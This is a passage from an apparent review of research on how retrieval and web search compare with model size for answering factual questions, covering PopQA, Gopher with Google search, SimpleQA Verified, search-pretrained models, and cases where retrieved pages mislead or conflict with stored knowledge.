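Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, compared the effects of retrieval and model size. They built PopQA, about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject is. On the 4,000 least popular questions, size made little difference. GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the strongest GPT-3 model scored 19%. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph beat that GPT-3 model on these questions. They concluded that increasing model size within practical limits would not help much with obscure facts. That looks too pessimistic now, given how many obscure founding dates the largest models in Li's test could recall,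 but retrieval let much smaller models answer questions about obscure subjects.

### A small model with search against a large one without

In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) used Google instead of a prepared index. They submitted each question to Google word for word, split the top 20 pages into paragraphs of six sentences and kept the 50 that best matched the question. A Gopher model, with 15 examples in its prompt and no further training, generated four answers from each paragraph. They then used a scoring rule to choose among the 200 candidates.

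The 7-billion-parameter Gopher model with search outperformed the 280-billion-parameter model without search on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one article. On Natural Questions, a 1-billion-parameter model with search also outperformed it, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed only five retrieved paragraphs to do so.

Much of this success came from reading many paragraphs and choosing well among the answers. When the largest Gopher wrote a single answer, search raised its score on Natural Questions only from 21.7 to 23.1. With 200 candidate answers, it scored 25.8 without search and 38.4 with search and the best scoring rule. The extra reading and scoring take more computation for each question, but the smaller models still did better than the largest closed-book model with the same amount of computation or less.

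Search did not make up for size on tests that require reasoning. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, includes one about whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater. No page is likely to answer this, so a model has to find how long a sloth can hold its breath and how long an episode lasts, and then compare them. On StrategyQA and on FEVER, a fact-checking test, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters scored close to chance without search, and search helped them little.

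Size also affects how well a model answers from a passage it is given, but proportionally much less than how well it answers from memory. In Kirstain and colleagues' tests with 2,048 labelled examples, going from 77 million to 3 billion parameters raised T5's score on Natural Questions from 58.7 to 82.0 (1.4 times as high) when the model had the passage, and from 4.0 to 17.5 (4.4 times as high) when it did not. Size can still make a large difference to reading on hard questions, as it did for the two Llama models that Lin and colleagues gave the right articles for SimpleQA.

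### Scores with search in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, looking facts up had made some of the hardest factual benchmarks easy. *SimpleQA Verified*, from Google, reports that the accuracy of 13 commercial models ranged from 10.2% to 55.3% without tools, and that performance was near perfect with them. It doesn't give individual models' scores with tools, so we can't tell whether the smallest models caught up completely.

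The way they built the test also favours search, because it left only questions that the open web answers clearly. They used models with search to check the reference answers, and removed or corrected questions on which sources disagreed. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers.

*Search Arena* (2025) found that SimpleQA questions differ from the requests users made to models equipped with search. Of the SimpleQA questions, 97% seek exact details such as a name or date, compared with only 41% of the users' requests. About half of the SimpleQA questions concern obscure subjects, compared with 7% of the requests. A near-perfect score on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence of how well the same system would explain or compare things.

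Small models gain a lot from search, but some gain much more than others. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two of them a DuckDuckGo search tool for a set of French trivia questions. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 51% without search and 63% with it, while Qwen3.5, with 9 billion, went from 47% to 79%. Qwen, a newer model trained to use tools, probably gained more because it writes better queries. By contrast, *KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports that Gemma 3's closed-book accuracy on the original SimpleQA rose only from 1.9% to 9.5% between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters.

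### Learning to search during pretraining

If searching is a skill, a model might learn it better by starting earlier. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, had a program insert queries into ordinary documents wherever a search might help predict what comes next, for instance between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and the date. They put the search results after each query and trained new models on the combined text with the loss

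L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over every token t outside the search results

The models learn to predict the document and the queries. They can use the search results to do so, but they aren't trained to reproduce those results.

Their 400-million-parameter model with search had a higher average score on eight question-answering tests than SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5, two open 3-billion-parameter models without search. It used roughly 6,700 times less pretraining computation than SmolLM3. The count of 400 million leaves out extra embedding tables. With those included, the model has 842 million parameters, less than a third as many as either of the other two.

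Comparing a model that searches with one that doesn't mostly shows that search works. For a more demanding comparison, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained ordinary models of the same sizes with the same amount of computation, and taught them to search only after pretraining. On these tests, a search-pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters matched or beat an ordinary one with 3.3 billion, more than twice its size.

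Part of the search-pretrained models' advantage came from their queries. When a stronger model wrote the queries for both kinds of model, the ordinary models improved more, so their own queries had probably been worse. With these queries, the search-pretrained models still led at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model led at 3.3 billion parameters. Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that a larger model's stored knowledge and reasoning may explain the reversal.

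Very small models remain weak even with search. A 360-million-parameter model pretrained this way on Wikipedia answered only 12.2% of open-domain questions correctly when it could search, compared with 3.2% for an ordinary model of the same size answering from memory.

### When the search misses

Retrieval can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues sorted the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered them correctly without retrieval and whether it did so with one retrieved paragraph. The numbers in brackets show how often that paragraph contained the answer.

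| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% of questions (83%) | 10% of questions (14%) |
| Wrong without it | 17% of questions (88%) | 49% of questions (11%) |

Adding the paragraph corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and spoiled 10%, for a net gain of 7 points. In most of the spoiled cases, the paragraph did not contain the answer, but GPT-3 followed it anyway. The spoiled answers were mainly to questions about well-known subjects, which GPT-3 could already answer without the paragraph.

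A system that always chose the better of its two answers, one from memory and one from search, would have scored 51%. Mallen and colleagues used search only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, set separately for each type of question. Their best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because their memory was rarely more reliable than search.

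Answers to questions with several steps are harder to find by searching. One HotpotQA question asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the man who was Ethiopia's emperor from 1930 to 1974. Searching Google for the whole question may not help, because the first step is to find out who the mother was. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, the 50 paragraphs contained the answer for 85.0% of Natural Questions items but only 55.5% of HotpotQA items.

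The largest Gopher scored far lower, at 38.4% and 30.3%. When the researchers gave it the passages that the datasets' annotators had marked, it reached 61.7% and 54.8%. Much of the error therefore arose after the search, when the model read the wrong paragraph or chose the wrong candidate. Exact-match scoring also marked some correct answers wrong, as it does in closed-book tests.

### When sources conflict

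A retrieved page can contradict what a model has stored, sometimes because the world has changed. Gopher's training text ended in November 2020. On 80 questions about later facts, search raised the largest model's score from 15.8% to 22.4%, still below the 28.1% it reached on a broader set of questions. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that outdated stored knowledge interfered. The evidence is weak because the improvement amounts to about five questions.

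In other cases the page is wrong. Ponkshe and colleagues edited retrieved texts so that they supported false answers, such as 1889 for Albert Einstein's year of birth instead of 1879. They measured a model's preference as

log P(original answer) − log P(false answer)

Search-pretrained models shifted further towards whichever answer the text supported, whether or not it was true. This helps when the stored fact is out of date, but it also makes the models more likely to repeat a page's mistakes. A model that has stored nothing about Einstein has little basis for rejecting a single page that gives 1889, so an open-book system still needs either some stored knowledge or several independent sources to catch such errors.

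### What stored knowledge is still good for

Speed is the simplest argument for keeping facts in parameters. Searching can be fast (DPR took about a millisecond per question on one server), but reading the results takes longer. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, adding a retrieved paragraph almost doubled the response time of a 6-billion-parameter model. Retrieving only when necessary cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. Building the index also takes time. For DPR, converting the passages into vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors and indexing them took another 8.5 hours, compared with about 30 minutes for a keyword index.

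It seems plausible that stored facts also help a model decide what to search for, but none of these experiments isolates this effect. If a model already knows that Haile Selassie was Ethiopia's emperor from 1930 to 1974, it can search for his name together with Yeshahework Yilma's. Without that fact, it needs an extra search, which could also fail. But Qwen wrote more useful queries than Llama in the French test despite recalling slightly fewer of the answers, so training in tool use may matter more than a large store of facts.

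It is also unclear why larger models are better at combining facts. They did better on StrategyQA and FEVER, but they both store more facts and reason better, and Gopher's results can't separate these effects. Ponkshe and colleagues' models offer a partial test, because those pretrained with search answered fewer questions from memory than ordinary models of the same size. On general language and common-sense tests, they were slightly worse than the ordinary models after pretraining and about equal after fine-tuning. Storing fewer facts did not noticeably harm their other abilities, at least up to 3.3 billion parameters.
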